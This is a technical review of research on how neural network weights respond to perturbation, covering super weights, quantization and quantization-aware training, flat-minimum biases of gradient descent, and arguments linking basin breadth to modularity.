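Random noise reveals little about the most damaging changes to a network's weights. Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction in weight space and moved their models along it. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance they tried.

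The expansion of the loss explains how a wide basin can contain such a cliff. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has curvature 1 in one direction and 0 in every other. On average, a random change to the weights raises the loss by one seven-billionth as much as an equally long change in the curved direction, because almost none of the random change lies in that direction.

A harmful direction in weight space can be a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing one weight could raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. The paper called such weights "super weights".

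*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Setting those weights to zero multiplied the perplexity of OLMo-1B by 3,663 and raised that of OLMo-7B from 9.59 to 42,024. Three other models also collapsed. On multiple-choice science questions, OLMo-1B fell almost to chance, but OLMo-7B fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, since a badly damaged model can still rank four given answers.

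For five further models, Subramanian and colleagues had no list of super weight positions, so they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. The test can't establish that, because a super weight triggers extreme activity in the network, and the largest weights don't necessarily do so. These five models may have critical weights elsewhere.

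Most weights in a large language model matter far less than a small subset does. *SparseGPT* (2023) describes a method that removes at least half of the weights of very large language models in one pass, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. The method selects which weights to remove, so this doesn't show that the models would tolerate random deletion. *Cherry on Top* reports that, across several families of models, a small subset of parameters has an outsized influence and the vast majority have very little.

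A model can sit in a basin, where it tolerates noise on every weight, and still fail when a single super weight is set to zero. Noise of 0.003 on every weight moves Qwen2.5-7B a total distance of about 250 but hardly changes any large weight. Setting one weight to zero moves a model only by the size of that weight, but removes the weight entirely.

Changes chosen by gradient descent can do similar damage. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning 4,096 weights chosen at random from the layers that contain most of the largest ones raised accuracy to 64.2%.

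A model does not seem to need its super weight to perform well. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a critical weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to repair the damage. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance through a different, more distributed route rather than by restoring the original weight. The model's dependence on a single weight therefore looks like a product of how training happened to proceed. Training that regularly deleted single weights would heavily penalise this dependence, but ordinary pretraining never deletes any.

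## Rounding the weights: quantization

Quantization replaces each weight in a network with one of a small set of allowed values. It changes almost every weight at once, and the change lasts as long as anyone uses the model. Unlike Gaussian noise, quantization is something developers do on purpose, because it saves money.

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes for its weights alone. At 4 bits it needs 15. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) describes quantization as the first optimization that most deployments try. According to *QUASAR* (2026), running language models is overtaking training as the main recurring cost, and developers are moving quickly to 4-bit formats. New chips support these formats directly. *QATFactory* (2026) describes a coming NVIDIA design in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a shared table of values.

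### Rounding after training and during training

The simplest method rounds the weights of a trained model. It divides the range between the smallest and largest weights in a group into equal steps of size D, then moves each weight to the nearest level. Four bits give 16 levels, separated by 15 steps. More careful methods also run example data through the network and choose the roundings that change each layer's output least.

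Quantization-aware training puts the rounding inside the training loop. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, describe the standard version:

1. Keep a full-precision copy of the weights, w.
2. Round it to get Q(w), and compute the loss with the rounded weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at Q(w).
4. Apply that gradient to the full-precision copy, so that w becomes w − η∇L(Q(w)).
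5. After training, discard w and use Q(w).

The rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the ordinary chain rule would give every weight a gradient of zero. Step 4 uses a slope of 1 instead, a method called the straight-through estimator. Small updates then build up in w until a weight crosses a rounding boundary and its rounded value jumps.

Suppose a single weight w is rounded to q, which can be 0 or 1, and the loss is ½(q − 0.3)². The gradient with respect to q is −0.3 when q = 0 and 0.7 when q = 1. If this gradient is applied to w with a learning rate of 0.1, w rises by 0.03 per step while it is below 0.5 and falls by 0.07 per step while it is above. It ends up oscillating around 0.5, the boundary between the two levels, although the best unrounded value is 0.3.

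### Rounding error as noise

If the weights are spread smoothly over many steps, the rounding error *e* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −D/2 and D/2. Its mean is zero and its variance is

(1/D) ∫ e² de = D²/12,

where the integral runs from −D/2 to D/2. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, found that the errors in a trained image network did have this uniform distribution. Putting s² = D²/12 into the earlier formula for random noise gives an expected rise in loss of about (D²/24) tr H.

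Over the same range, 8-bit rounding has 255 steps and 4-bit rounding has 15, so the 4-bit steps are 17 times as wide. The expected damage is therefore 17², or 289, times as large.

Measurements in *When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) allow a rough check of the estimated ratio of 289. Armstrong rounded the weights of the language model Pythia-160m at 154 points in its training. At the last point, 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 517% and 8-bit rounding raised it by 0.79%. The corresponding increases in loss were 1.82 and 0.0079, a ratio of about 230. At step 70,000 of 143,000, the ratio was about 100. The estimate should be somewhat too high here because each 4-bit range covered only 128 weights while each 8-bit range covered a whole row, which made the 8-bit steps coarser than in the calculation.

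The noise model does worse when a group contains an outlier. Suppose 127 weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives a 4-bit step of 0.013. Adding one weight of 1.0 increases the step to 0.073 and raises the expected damage from rounding the other 127 about 30-fold. This is one reason to use small groups.

Errors can also be correlated, whereas the formula assumes that they are independent. Suppose two inputs are always equal, so that only the sum of their weights matters. If both weights are 0.4, rounding each to the nearest whole number gives a sum of 0 instead of 0.8. Rounding one up and the other down gives 1, which is much closer, even though the weight rounded up moves further. GPTQ, a widely used method of rounding after training, exploits such correlations by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for errors in those already rounded.

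Some networks contain thresholds, which curvature can't describe. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many blocks of weights, called experts, and runs only the few with the highest scores. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* points out that an error can change the choice of experts only if it is larger than the smallest gap between scores.

Finally, the loss may be flat near the trained weights and steep further out, as in the basins that Chen and colleagues found. Rounding to a point outside a basin raises the loss more when the walls are steeper, but the Hessian at the basin's centre contains no information about the walls. In a two-weight example, Li and colleagues show that a method guided by the Hessian can choose a rounded point outside the basin even though a neighbouring one lies inside.

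### One rounded point or a neighbourhood

Rounding the weights after training creates no pressure toward weights that tolerate rounding, because the training loss doesn't include its effects. That pressure arises only if developers compare several models and keep the ones that rounding damages least. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) recommend something similar: that developers measure the damage from rounding whenever they choose training settings.

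Quantization-aware training does apply pressure at every step, but it requires less robustness than training with weight noise. Suppose rounding shifted the weights by a fixed, known vector δ. Training could then move the weights to θ* − δ, where θ* is the ordinary minimum, and rounding would bring them back to θ* without raising the loss, however sharp the minimum. Real rounding errors vary with the weights, but training still only has to find one set of allowed values with a low loss, whatever the loss at neighbouring settings.

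This may still favour flat regions indirectly, since a narrow valley is less likely to contain an allowed point. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) gives an example with one weight. Rounding raises the loss from 5.0 to 19.4 at a sharp minimum, but only from 13.0 to 13.8 at a flat one. Training with rounding therefore favours the flat minimum, though it would favour the sharp one if an allowed point happened to fall at the bottom of the sharp valley.

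Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether a network that tolerates rounding to one precision also tolerates rounding to another. They rounded the weights and activations of ResNet-18, and the table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs it then classified correctly.

| Training | Tested at 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2 | 63.8 | 0.3 |
| With 8-bit rounding | 70.1 | 60.2 | 0.1 |
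| With 6-bit rounding | – | 69.6 | 11.3 |
| With 4-bit rounding | – | – | 57.5 |
| With a strong gradient penalty | 63.8 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

Training with 8-bit rounding left the network slightly less tolerant of 6-bit rounding than ordinary training did. The network in the last row was instead trained with a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, which limits, to first order, the harm from any change that moves each weight by no more than a set amount. It did almost as well at 4 bits as the network trained for 4 bits, but its accuracy without rounding was 64.0%, compared with 69.7% after ordinary training.

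Tolerance to rounding carried over better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When tested with 4-bit weights, a ResNet-18 trained with 8-bit weights scored 86.2%, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary network. However, both networks were also tested with 4-bit activations, and only the first had trained with them.

A tiny change in the grid can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. In *Robust Quantization*, Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 with 4-bit rounding and then changed the step size for its weights by 2%. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to below 10%. The one-weight example suggests a possible reason. If the straight-through estimator leaves many weights near rounding boundaries, a slight shift of the boundaries will change their rounded values.

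Developers can design a single training run for several precisions. After the run described in *Bit-by-Bit* (2026), Mistral-7B averaged 73.5 on a set of benchmarks with 8-bit weights, 73.2 with 4-bit weights and 65.4 with 2-bit weights. Another approach replaces the rounding with random noise during training, which *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) describes as smoothing the loss surface. The network then has to tolerate random changes to its weights, as it does in weight-noise training.

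Shkolnik and colleagues instead added a penalty that spreads each layer's weights evenly over their range, which leaves no outliers. When they rounded ResNet-50's weights to 2 bits after training, its accuracy was 64.2% with the penalty and 10.3% without it. Evenly spread weights therefore make a network more tolerant of rounding. The experiment doesn't show that training a network to tolerate rounding would spread its weights evenly, because the penalty spread them directly.

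### Does training with rounding find flatter minima?

AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024) argue in *QGen* that quantization makes networks less sensitive to further weight changes. They compared image networks trained at 2, 4 and 8 bits with full-precision networks, and the result depended heavily on how sensitivity was measured. On one measure of average sensitivity, only 13 of 33 quantized networks were less sensitive than their full-precision counterparts. When the measure scaled each change to the size of the weight, 31 of the 33 were.

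The full-precision networks usually had larger weights, which accounts for some of the difference. AskariHemmat and colleagues prefer the scaled measure because earlier studies found that it better predicts performance on new examples. It's also the better choice if the expected changes are proportional to the weights. For changes of fixed size, their results show no general advantage for quantized networks.

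Their theoretical argument is weaker. They model the rounding error as random noise, independent of the network's gradients, and conclude that training with rounding penalises sensitivity to weight changes. But training can adapt to the particular errors that rounding makes, so the network may perform well at the rounded weights without tolerating other small changes to them.

*WinQ* (2026) found low curvature in a Llama model with about a billion parameters after training with 1-, 2- and 3-bit rounding. The weights had settled in flat regions around saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, and training had slowed. This kind of flatness may reflect difficulty in training rather than a tendency to reach robust solutions.

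Li and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on flattening. When the rounded weights lie on a basin's wall, the steep gradient there points back towards the basin, so updates move them inside. They proved that, under certain conditions on the landscape and the grid, the rounded weights enter the basin in a finite number of steps, though they may still be near its edge.

The experiments fit this account. In image networks, ordinary training for the same number of extra steps, followed by rounding, did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come only from longer training. In a language model with 213 million parameters, training with 4-bit rounding moved the weights a much shorter distance from their original values than GPTQ did, and in a direction about 92 degrees from GPTQ's. Training seems to have found a different rounded point rather than making GPTQ's point safe. The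 language-model result comes from a single run.

### Training length and the learning rate

Developers still round most models' weights only after training, so the models' tolerance for rounding depends on what ordinary training happens to produce. In earlier papers, Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al. concluded that rounding does more damage to models trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer et al. argue that the learning-rate schedule explains most of that trend.

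Researchers rounded the weights of checkpoints from six families of language models to 3 and 4 bits. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from rounding rose early in that period, stayed fairly steady for the rest of it, then increased sharply when the learning rate fell at the end of training.

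They then trained their own model with 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at different points. After the learning rate fell, rounding did similar damage whether training had lasted 12 billion tokens or 100 billion. The trace of the Hessian stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply as it fell, as the noise model would predict. Rounding did less damage to models trained with higher peak learning rates, even though it moved their weights further.

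Training length does matter under some schedules. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that quantization did more damage after longer runs. Springer and colleagues used cosine schedules in their experiments with Gaussian noise, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Armstrong's model, also trained on a cosine schedule, became far more fragile late in training:

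| Training step | Perplexity without rounding | Rise at 4 bits | Rise at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The sharp increase began when ordinary perplexity stopped improving. The learning rate was still at 45% of its maximum at that point, and Armstrong concludes that the immediate cause is continued updates after convergence, not the falling learning rate alone. One run isn't enough to separate these explanations, because the learning rate was falling throughout that period.

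Armstrong also calls 8-bit rounding "entirely immune" and infers that the problem is specific to the coarse 4-bit grid, but the table doesn't support this. Between steps 70,000 and 143,000, the damage from 8-bit rounding grew about sevenfold, and the damage from 4-bit rounding, measured as loss, grew about seventeenfold. General growth in sensitivity to weight changes would explain most of both increases. Armstrong has better evidence that outliers aren't the cause, since extreme weights became less common as the damage grew.

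Averaging weights can reduce the damage from rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights from several points in a training run with a constant learning rate. The averaged model performed worse at full precision than models trained with a falling learning rate, but better after 3-bit rounding. Developers who want models that tolerate rounding therefore have variation to select from.

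### Large models trained with rounding

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a family of mixture-of-experts models in two sizes, 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, describes rounding weights to 4 bits during training. The training code kept a 32-bit copy of the expert weights, rounded it to 4 bits, converted the result to an 8-bit format for computation, and passed the gradients straight back to the 32-bit copy. When the models generated text for reinforcement learning, they used the actual 4-bit weights.

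DeepSeek introduced this 4-bit rounding only in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining on general text. The rounding applied to the expert weights and one part of the attention mechanism, while most other weights are in an 8-bit format. The pressure to tolerate rounding therefore came after pretraining had shaped most of the network. *MobileMoE* (2026) also reports introducing 4-bit weights only in a separate final stage, for a much smaller model meant for phones and other devices.

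The 4-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used also changes the noise. Before scaling, its positive levels are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so rounding errors are larger for large weights. This noise is closer to proportional than to constant in size, and proportional noise favours spreading a signal over parallel paths. Nobody seems to have checked whether training in this format spreads signals in this way.

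A later Hugging Face page offers a version of the larger model converted to another 4-bit format, NVFP4, without further training. Comparing the two versions closely would test whether DeepSeek's training made the model tolerate rounding to grids other than the one it was trained with.

### Exact zeros and fixed wiring

If one of the allowed values is zero, rounding can remove connections. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With a 4-bit step of 0.4σ, about 16% of the weights lie within 0.2σ of zero and are rounded to zero. If the only levels are −σ, 0 and σ, 38% of the weights become zero. These ternary weights need log₂3, or about 1.58, bits each.

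Proportional noise cannot restore a connection whose weight is exactly zero, so a finished ternary network has the kind of fixed wiring that the adaptation theorems assume. During training the wiring can still change, because the full-precision copy of the weights keeps changing and a zero weight can become nonzero again.

The best evidence that zeros matter comes from networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to tell two kinds of image apart, then replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. This made connections that had hardly mattered as strong as any other. Networks that separated very different images still worked well, but those that separated similar images did no better than chance. Setting the smallest weights to zero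 and rounding only the rest to +1 or −1 restored the second group's accuracy.

On the easier task, shuffling the sizes of the weights while keeping every connection's sign also left accuracy nearly unchanged. Much of what these networks learned is therefore in the pattern of signs and missing connections. But ordinary training produced that pattern, so it isn't a response to rounding.

Most evidence on networks trained with ternary weights concerns performance. *Ternary Mamba* (2026) reports that a language model's perplexity on web text fell from 21.67 to 20.65 as training with ternary weights increased from 102 million to 307 million tokens. But two networks can have the same perplexity and quite different wiring. A more direct test of how ternary weights affect wiring would train ternary and full-precision networks on tasks with separable parts, like those of Qian and colleagues, and count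 the connections between the parts of each network that handle them.

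## The preference of training for flat minima

Trained networks tolerate some noise in their weights, even though ordinary training adds no such noise and its loss measures only errors on the training examples. A common explanation is that stochastic gradient descent tends to settle in flat minima, where small weight changes raise the loss only slightly.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima do better on new examples. About twenty years later, Keskar and colleagues linked training on large batches to sharp minima and worse performance on new examples. Foret and colleagues then made flatness an explicit goal of training with sharpness-aware minimisation, the worst-case method that Jacobson and colleagues tested. If g is the gradient before the worst-case shift and ρ is the length of the shift, the gradient after the shift is roughly g + ρHg/‖g‖. Since Hg/‖g‖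 is the gradient of ‖g‖, the method approximately minimises L + ρ‖g‖. It needs about twice as much computation per step as ordinary training.

Most of this work was about performance on new examples. Flatter solutions do better on these in some settings and worse in others, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. But training could still tend to reach flat minima, and so produce networks that tolerate weight changes, even if flatness did not improve performance on new examples.

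### Step size, gradient noise and volume

Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in a narrow minimum. For a single weight w with loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step of size η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and leaves w further away than before. With η = 0.1, the limit on λ is 20. At λ = 15 the distance to the minimum halves with each step, and at λ = 25 it grows by half.

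In a network, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness. Kalra and colleagues describe how training above the limit leaves its current valley in the loss and eventually settles in a flatter region. But the limit only sets a maximum, and with a constant learning rate, sharpness typically falls at first, then climbs to about 2/η and hovers there. The climb is called progressive sharpening, and the hovering is called the edge of stability.

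Gradient noise is a second possible cause. Each step uses a small batch of examples, so its gradient is partly random. If the noise in the one-weight example has variance v, the weight never comes to rest. Its variance settles at about ηv/(2λ) when ηλ is small, and this raises the average loss by

(λ/2) · ηv/(2λ) = ηv/4.

Curvature barely changes the extra loss caused by gradient noise, because a given displacement raises the loss more in a sharp valley but the weight is also pulled back harder. With learning rate η = 0.1 and gradient noise variance v = 1, the exact extra loss is 0.0251 at curvature λ = 0.1 and 0.0263 at λ = 1. The extra loss depends mainly on how much the gradients fluctuate, so noise favours flat minima only where gradients fluctuate less in flat places than in sharp ones, as they often do. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026),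 gradient noise tends to align with curvature, and training on small batches usually ends at flatter solutions than training on the full data at the same learning rate.

The third cause is volume, since a random search is more likely to end up in a large region than a small one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, model training as descent with random jitter of strength τ, which is proportional to η/B for batch size B. After long enough, the probability of finding the network in basin i is proportional to

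exp(−L_i/τ)/√(det H_i),

where L_i is the loss at the bottom. Between equally deep basins, the odds are the ratio of their volumes. Small differences add up across many weights. If one basin is 1% less curved than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 150 times as large. The sharper basin would need a loss about 5τ lower to be equally likely, so noisy training favours width and quieter training favours depth.

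This result assumes tiny steps and unlimited time to move between basins. Real training has neither, so I would use the formula to predict the direction of the preference but not its size.

### Rescaling the layers

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input on, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no output but can greatly change the sharpness, as in the earlier example with two weights whose product must be 1. Any function that a network computes at a flat minimum can therefore also be computed at an arbitrarily sharp one, so flatness by itself can't explain why the function does well on new examples.

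The objection matters less for tolerance of weight changes. Rescaling can make a network more fragile to changes of fixed size, but not to proportional ones, as the earlier weight-noise example showed. Flatness is still a real property, but the term means little unless the perturbation is specified.

Another reply is to use a measure of curvature that rescaling can't change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to each change of weights. It concludes that training tends to reach minima that are flat by this measure. But when a network fits its data perfectly under squared error, the Hessian and the usual Fisher matrix are proportional. Every such minimum with the same number of free directions then gets the same score, including minima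 that differ greatly in how much fixed-size noise they tolerate.

A better reply is to work out which of the rescaled versions training reaches. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved this for deep linear networks with noisy training labels. They assumed that stochastic gradient descent minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared batch gradient, the penalty from the one-weight example. Among the infinitely many minima, this selects solutions that all have the same Hessian trace, wherever training started.

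If the label noise is independent and equally strong on every output, the selected trace is the smallest possible, but otherwise it can be far larger. Suppose a two-layer network must copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. With label noise of standard deviation 1 on both outputs, the formula for the selected trace gives 8, the minimum. If the standard deviation on the second output falls to 0.01, the formula gives about 146, although solutions with a trace of 8 still exist.

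In the gradients, a signal's hidden-layer activity multiplies the noise from both outputs, whereas the outgoing weight to the clean output multiplies only that output's tiny noise. Training can therefore reduce the fluctuations by shrinking the clean signal to 0.12 of its size with the incoming weight and amplifying it again with an outgoing weight of 8.4. Both weights would be 1 at the flattest solution.

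Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions under uneven label noise in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. Switching to full-batch gradients stopped the drift towards sharpness. This is good evidence that the pattern of gradient noise affects whether it pushes training towards or away from tolerance of weight changes.

### Whether flatness lasts

Zhou and colleagues tracked the loss surface during pretraining of language models with 93 and 170 million parameters. Early in training, sharpness jumped at the first update and then fell steeply, and the surface widened along a random direction. The learning rate stayed constant after its initial warm-up.

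Batch size mattered later in training. They trained the larger model for 20,480 steps at five batch sizes, from 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Smaller batches gave wider basins but higher losses, as their theory predicts. But every run had the same number of steps, so the largest-batch run processed about 160 billion tokens and the smallest about 10 billion. Springer and colleagues found that longer training alone makes models more sensitive to weight noise, so some of the difference in width may come from the extra data.

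Another of their experiments isolates the noise better, although it measured losses rather than the widths of the minima. Dividing the learning rate by 16 had almost the same effect on the loss as multiplying the batch size by 16 at the same point, and both changes reduce τ by the same factor.

Most large models train with a falling learning rate η, which raises the ceiling on sharpness, 2/η. In the example above, a tenfold cut in the rate raises the ceiling from 20 to 200. Kalra and colleagues tested whether sharpness rises with the ceiling, using published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 7B. Computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue takes too much compute at that size, so they searched for the smallest step along the training update that would raise the loss. They call 2 divided by this step size the critical sharpness.

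Critical sharpness fell quickly at first. It then rose as the learning rate declined, through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion tokens. In a smaller model, the curvature stayed near the ceiling while the learning rate was constant and increased when the learning rate fell. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the early flattening is real but much of it can disappear as the learning rate falls.

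Critical sharpness describes only the direction in which training is moving, so on its own it doesn't show how well a model tolerates random weight changes. The trace of the Hessian does measure this tolerance, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that it also rose as the learning rate fell.

The direction of a parameter change matters in fine-tuning too. Kalra and colleagues computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text, then measured how far the model could move along each update before its loss on pretraining text increased. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, critical sharpness for the pretraining text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks they checked. Adding pretraining text to the mixture lowered this sharpness. A model may therefore tolerate random changes well but tolerate only small changes in the direction that a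 new task requires.

Sharpness does not always rise during training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only when it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows the increase. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that if every run ends at the same sharpness, the initialisation determines whether sharpness rises or falls, so neither trend shows a preference.

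*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (August 2026) seems at first to show that flatness appears early and then erodes. Yang, Shi and colleagues froze the first layers of image networks at different stages of training and retrained the remaining layers. Layers frozen early led to flatter loss surfaces than layers frozen late. On corrupted photographs, stopping updates to the first layers early raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 42.5%, and returning those layers to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%.

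However, Yang and colleagues measured flatness by perturbing the images, not the weights, so their study is about tolerance of input changes. "Emerges early" may be the wrong description even of that tolerance. In a smaller network, they froze the layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and robustness declined slightly with later freezing. Layers frozen at epoch 0 have learned nothing, so the benefit of freezing may come more from not fitting them to clean images than from anything they learned early in training.

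For weights, the closest evidence still comes from the ordinary image network that Jacobson and colleagues tracked during training. Its accuracy under weight noise peaked early and then declined, so training evidently passes through flatter regions than the ones where it stops.

### Parameters hidden inside modules

If training favours flat minima to some extent, it may also favour particular structures. Wentworth proposed that these would be modules, meaning parts with many parameters inside and a narrow interface to everything else. Suppose a module has 1,000 parameters but passes only two numbers to the rest of the system. Many changes to its parameters will leave those two numbers unchanged, so they don't affect the rest of the system. The more such changes there are, the broader the optimum, so a search that favours broad optima should favour modules.

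A commenter on the follow-up project pointed out that an undivided network also has many parameters behind a narrow interface, its own inputs and outputs, so by the same argument it has many hidden parameter changes. Dividing the network might even reduce their number, because the network must then produce particular signals at the internal interface as well as at the output.

A small linear network with four inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs supports the objection. Each output depends on its own pair of inputs. The network has 60 weights, but eight numbers define its function, one for each combination of input and output. At every solution, the weights can move in 52 independent directions without changing the function to first order, whether the hidden units form two separate groups or all carry mixtures of the two pairs of inputs.

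The remaining directions don't favour modules either. As in the earlier linear networks, rotating the hidden activities turns a modular solution into a mixed one. This also rotates weight space without stretching it, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian stays the same. The two solutions are therefore equally flat, whether flatness is measured by the trace, the largest eigenvalue or the volume of the low-loss region. Qian and colleagues found modules under noise that grew with activity, which is a different pressure from flatness.

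Nonlinear networks lack this rotational freedom, so their modular and mixed solutions can differ in breadth. But counting hidden parameters isn't enough to tell which would be broader.

Wentworth also made an argument he called more questionable, that most changes to a single parameter in a modular system damage only one module and leave the others working. This helps only if the system can manage without the damaged module; a healthy liver does little for an animal whose heart has failed.

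Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested that modules in animal bodies may have nearly the opposite function. A small mutation can add an entire body segment, which is a large change but not necessarily a harmful one. On this view, evolution favours modules because they let small genetic changes have big, usable effects, rather than because they help animals tolerate mutations.

### The determinant argument

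Wentworth's mathematical argument measures the width of an optimum by the determinant of its Hessian. For two parameters,

det H = H₁₁H₂₂ − H₁₂².

The off-diagonal entry H₁₂ measures how strongly the parameters interact, and the determinant shrinks as the interaction grows. Wentworth concluded that an optimum is broadest when interactions are small, and therefore that breadth favours weakly interacting modules.

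The first step is right, but the conclusion has the wrong sign. The volume of the low-loss region is proportional to 1/√(det H), so a smaller determinant means a larger region. Take H = [[1, b], [b, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 1 + b and 1 − b:

| Interaction b | det H | Average: tr H | Worst direction: λ_max | Size of region: 1/√(det H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
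| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.29 |

If the loss may rise by at most 0.02, the permitted region at b = 0 is a circle of radius 0.2. At b = 0.9 it is an ellipse that extends 0.145 from its center in the sharp direction and 0.632 in the flat one. The ellipse has about 2.3 times the area of the circle because the interaction lets a change in one parameter compensate for a change in the other. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula, training would be about 2.3 times as likely to end in the basin with the strong interaction as in an equally deep one without it.

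The same holds for modules of any size. If the curvature within each module is fixed, then by Fischer's inequality the determinant is largest, and so the low-loss region is smallest, when the modules don't interact.

Other measures give different results. Independent noise on both parameters does the same average damage at every b, because the trace is always 2. A mutation that changes only one parameter is also equally harmful at every b. Only the worst-case measure supports Wentworth's conclusion, because the largest eigenvalue rises with the interaction. Sharpness-aware minimisation in its worst-direction form would therefore favour weak interactions here, while a search that favours volume would favour strong ones.

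Readers noticed the problem soon after Wentworth published the post. He replied that he might well have made a sign error that would make the argument exactly wrong, and wondered whether he had held the wrong quantities fixed. One commenter suggested using the inverse of the Hessian, whose determinant does grow with the size of the region.

That repair works only if the diagonal entries of the inverse of H are held fixed, instead of those of H itself. The diagonal entries of H give the damage from moving one parameter while the others stay put, while those of the inverse show how far each parameter can move if the others are free to compensate. If the inverse's diagonal entries are fixed at 1 and its off-diagonal entry rises from 0 to 0.9, the region shrinks to 44% of its size, so weaker interactions give a larger region. But neither evolution nor training holds either set of entries fixed,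 so the algebra alone can't show which kind of design a search will find.

### Overlapping features and larger modules

A team that Wentworth mentored took up the question in 2022. CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, worked out what the Hessian's entries mean in a network f that fits its training examples perfectly. The entry for weights j and k is then proportional to

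Σ (∂f/∂θ_j)(∂f/∂θ_k),

summed over the examples. They treat each derivative as a feature of the input. In the function θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), for instance, the features are 1, x and cos(x). Large features that vary independently make the basin narrow, while overlapping ones widen it.

Their result explains where the matrix [[1, b], [b, 1]] might come from. The matrix describes two features of equal size whose overlap is b. When b = 1, both weights control the same feature, so one can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the loss. An earlier post, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, similarly linked flat basins to linear dependence among the derivatives.

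Breadth therefore favours computing the answer with few independent features, and having several weights control the same feature. This differs from favouring modules, because two modules that work on unrelated inputs will tend to have unrelated features, which is the b = 0 case. There may still be a weaker connection between breadth and modularity, because a module that passes on a short summary discards information, which tends to reduce the number of independent features. Bushnaq cautioned in the comments that the team was far from able to make concrete claims about what selection would produce.

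The derivation also assumes a perfect fit, which removes a second term from the Hessian. The team was unsure what would happen without a perfect fit, and language models never predict their training text perfectly. A commenter objected that the formula looks cleaner than it usually is because the post assumes a network with a single output and uses an example function that is linear in its parameters.

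Curvature can also fail to distinguish broad basins from narrow ones. A reply to the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the example of a loss w²ᵏ with its minimum at w = 0. The second derivative there is zero for every k above 1, but the basins have different widths. If the loss may rise by 0.0001, w can move by 0.01 when k = 1, by 0.1 when k = 2 and by 0.22 when k = 3. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies such minima, replaces the determinant with a number that measures how fast the basin's volume shrinks as the permitted loss falls. In this example the number is 1/(2k), and lower values mean broader basins. The theory includes a proof that Bayesian learning, which uses the data to assign a probability to every setting of the weights, favours low values, but how closely gradient descent follows the same preference is a separate question.

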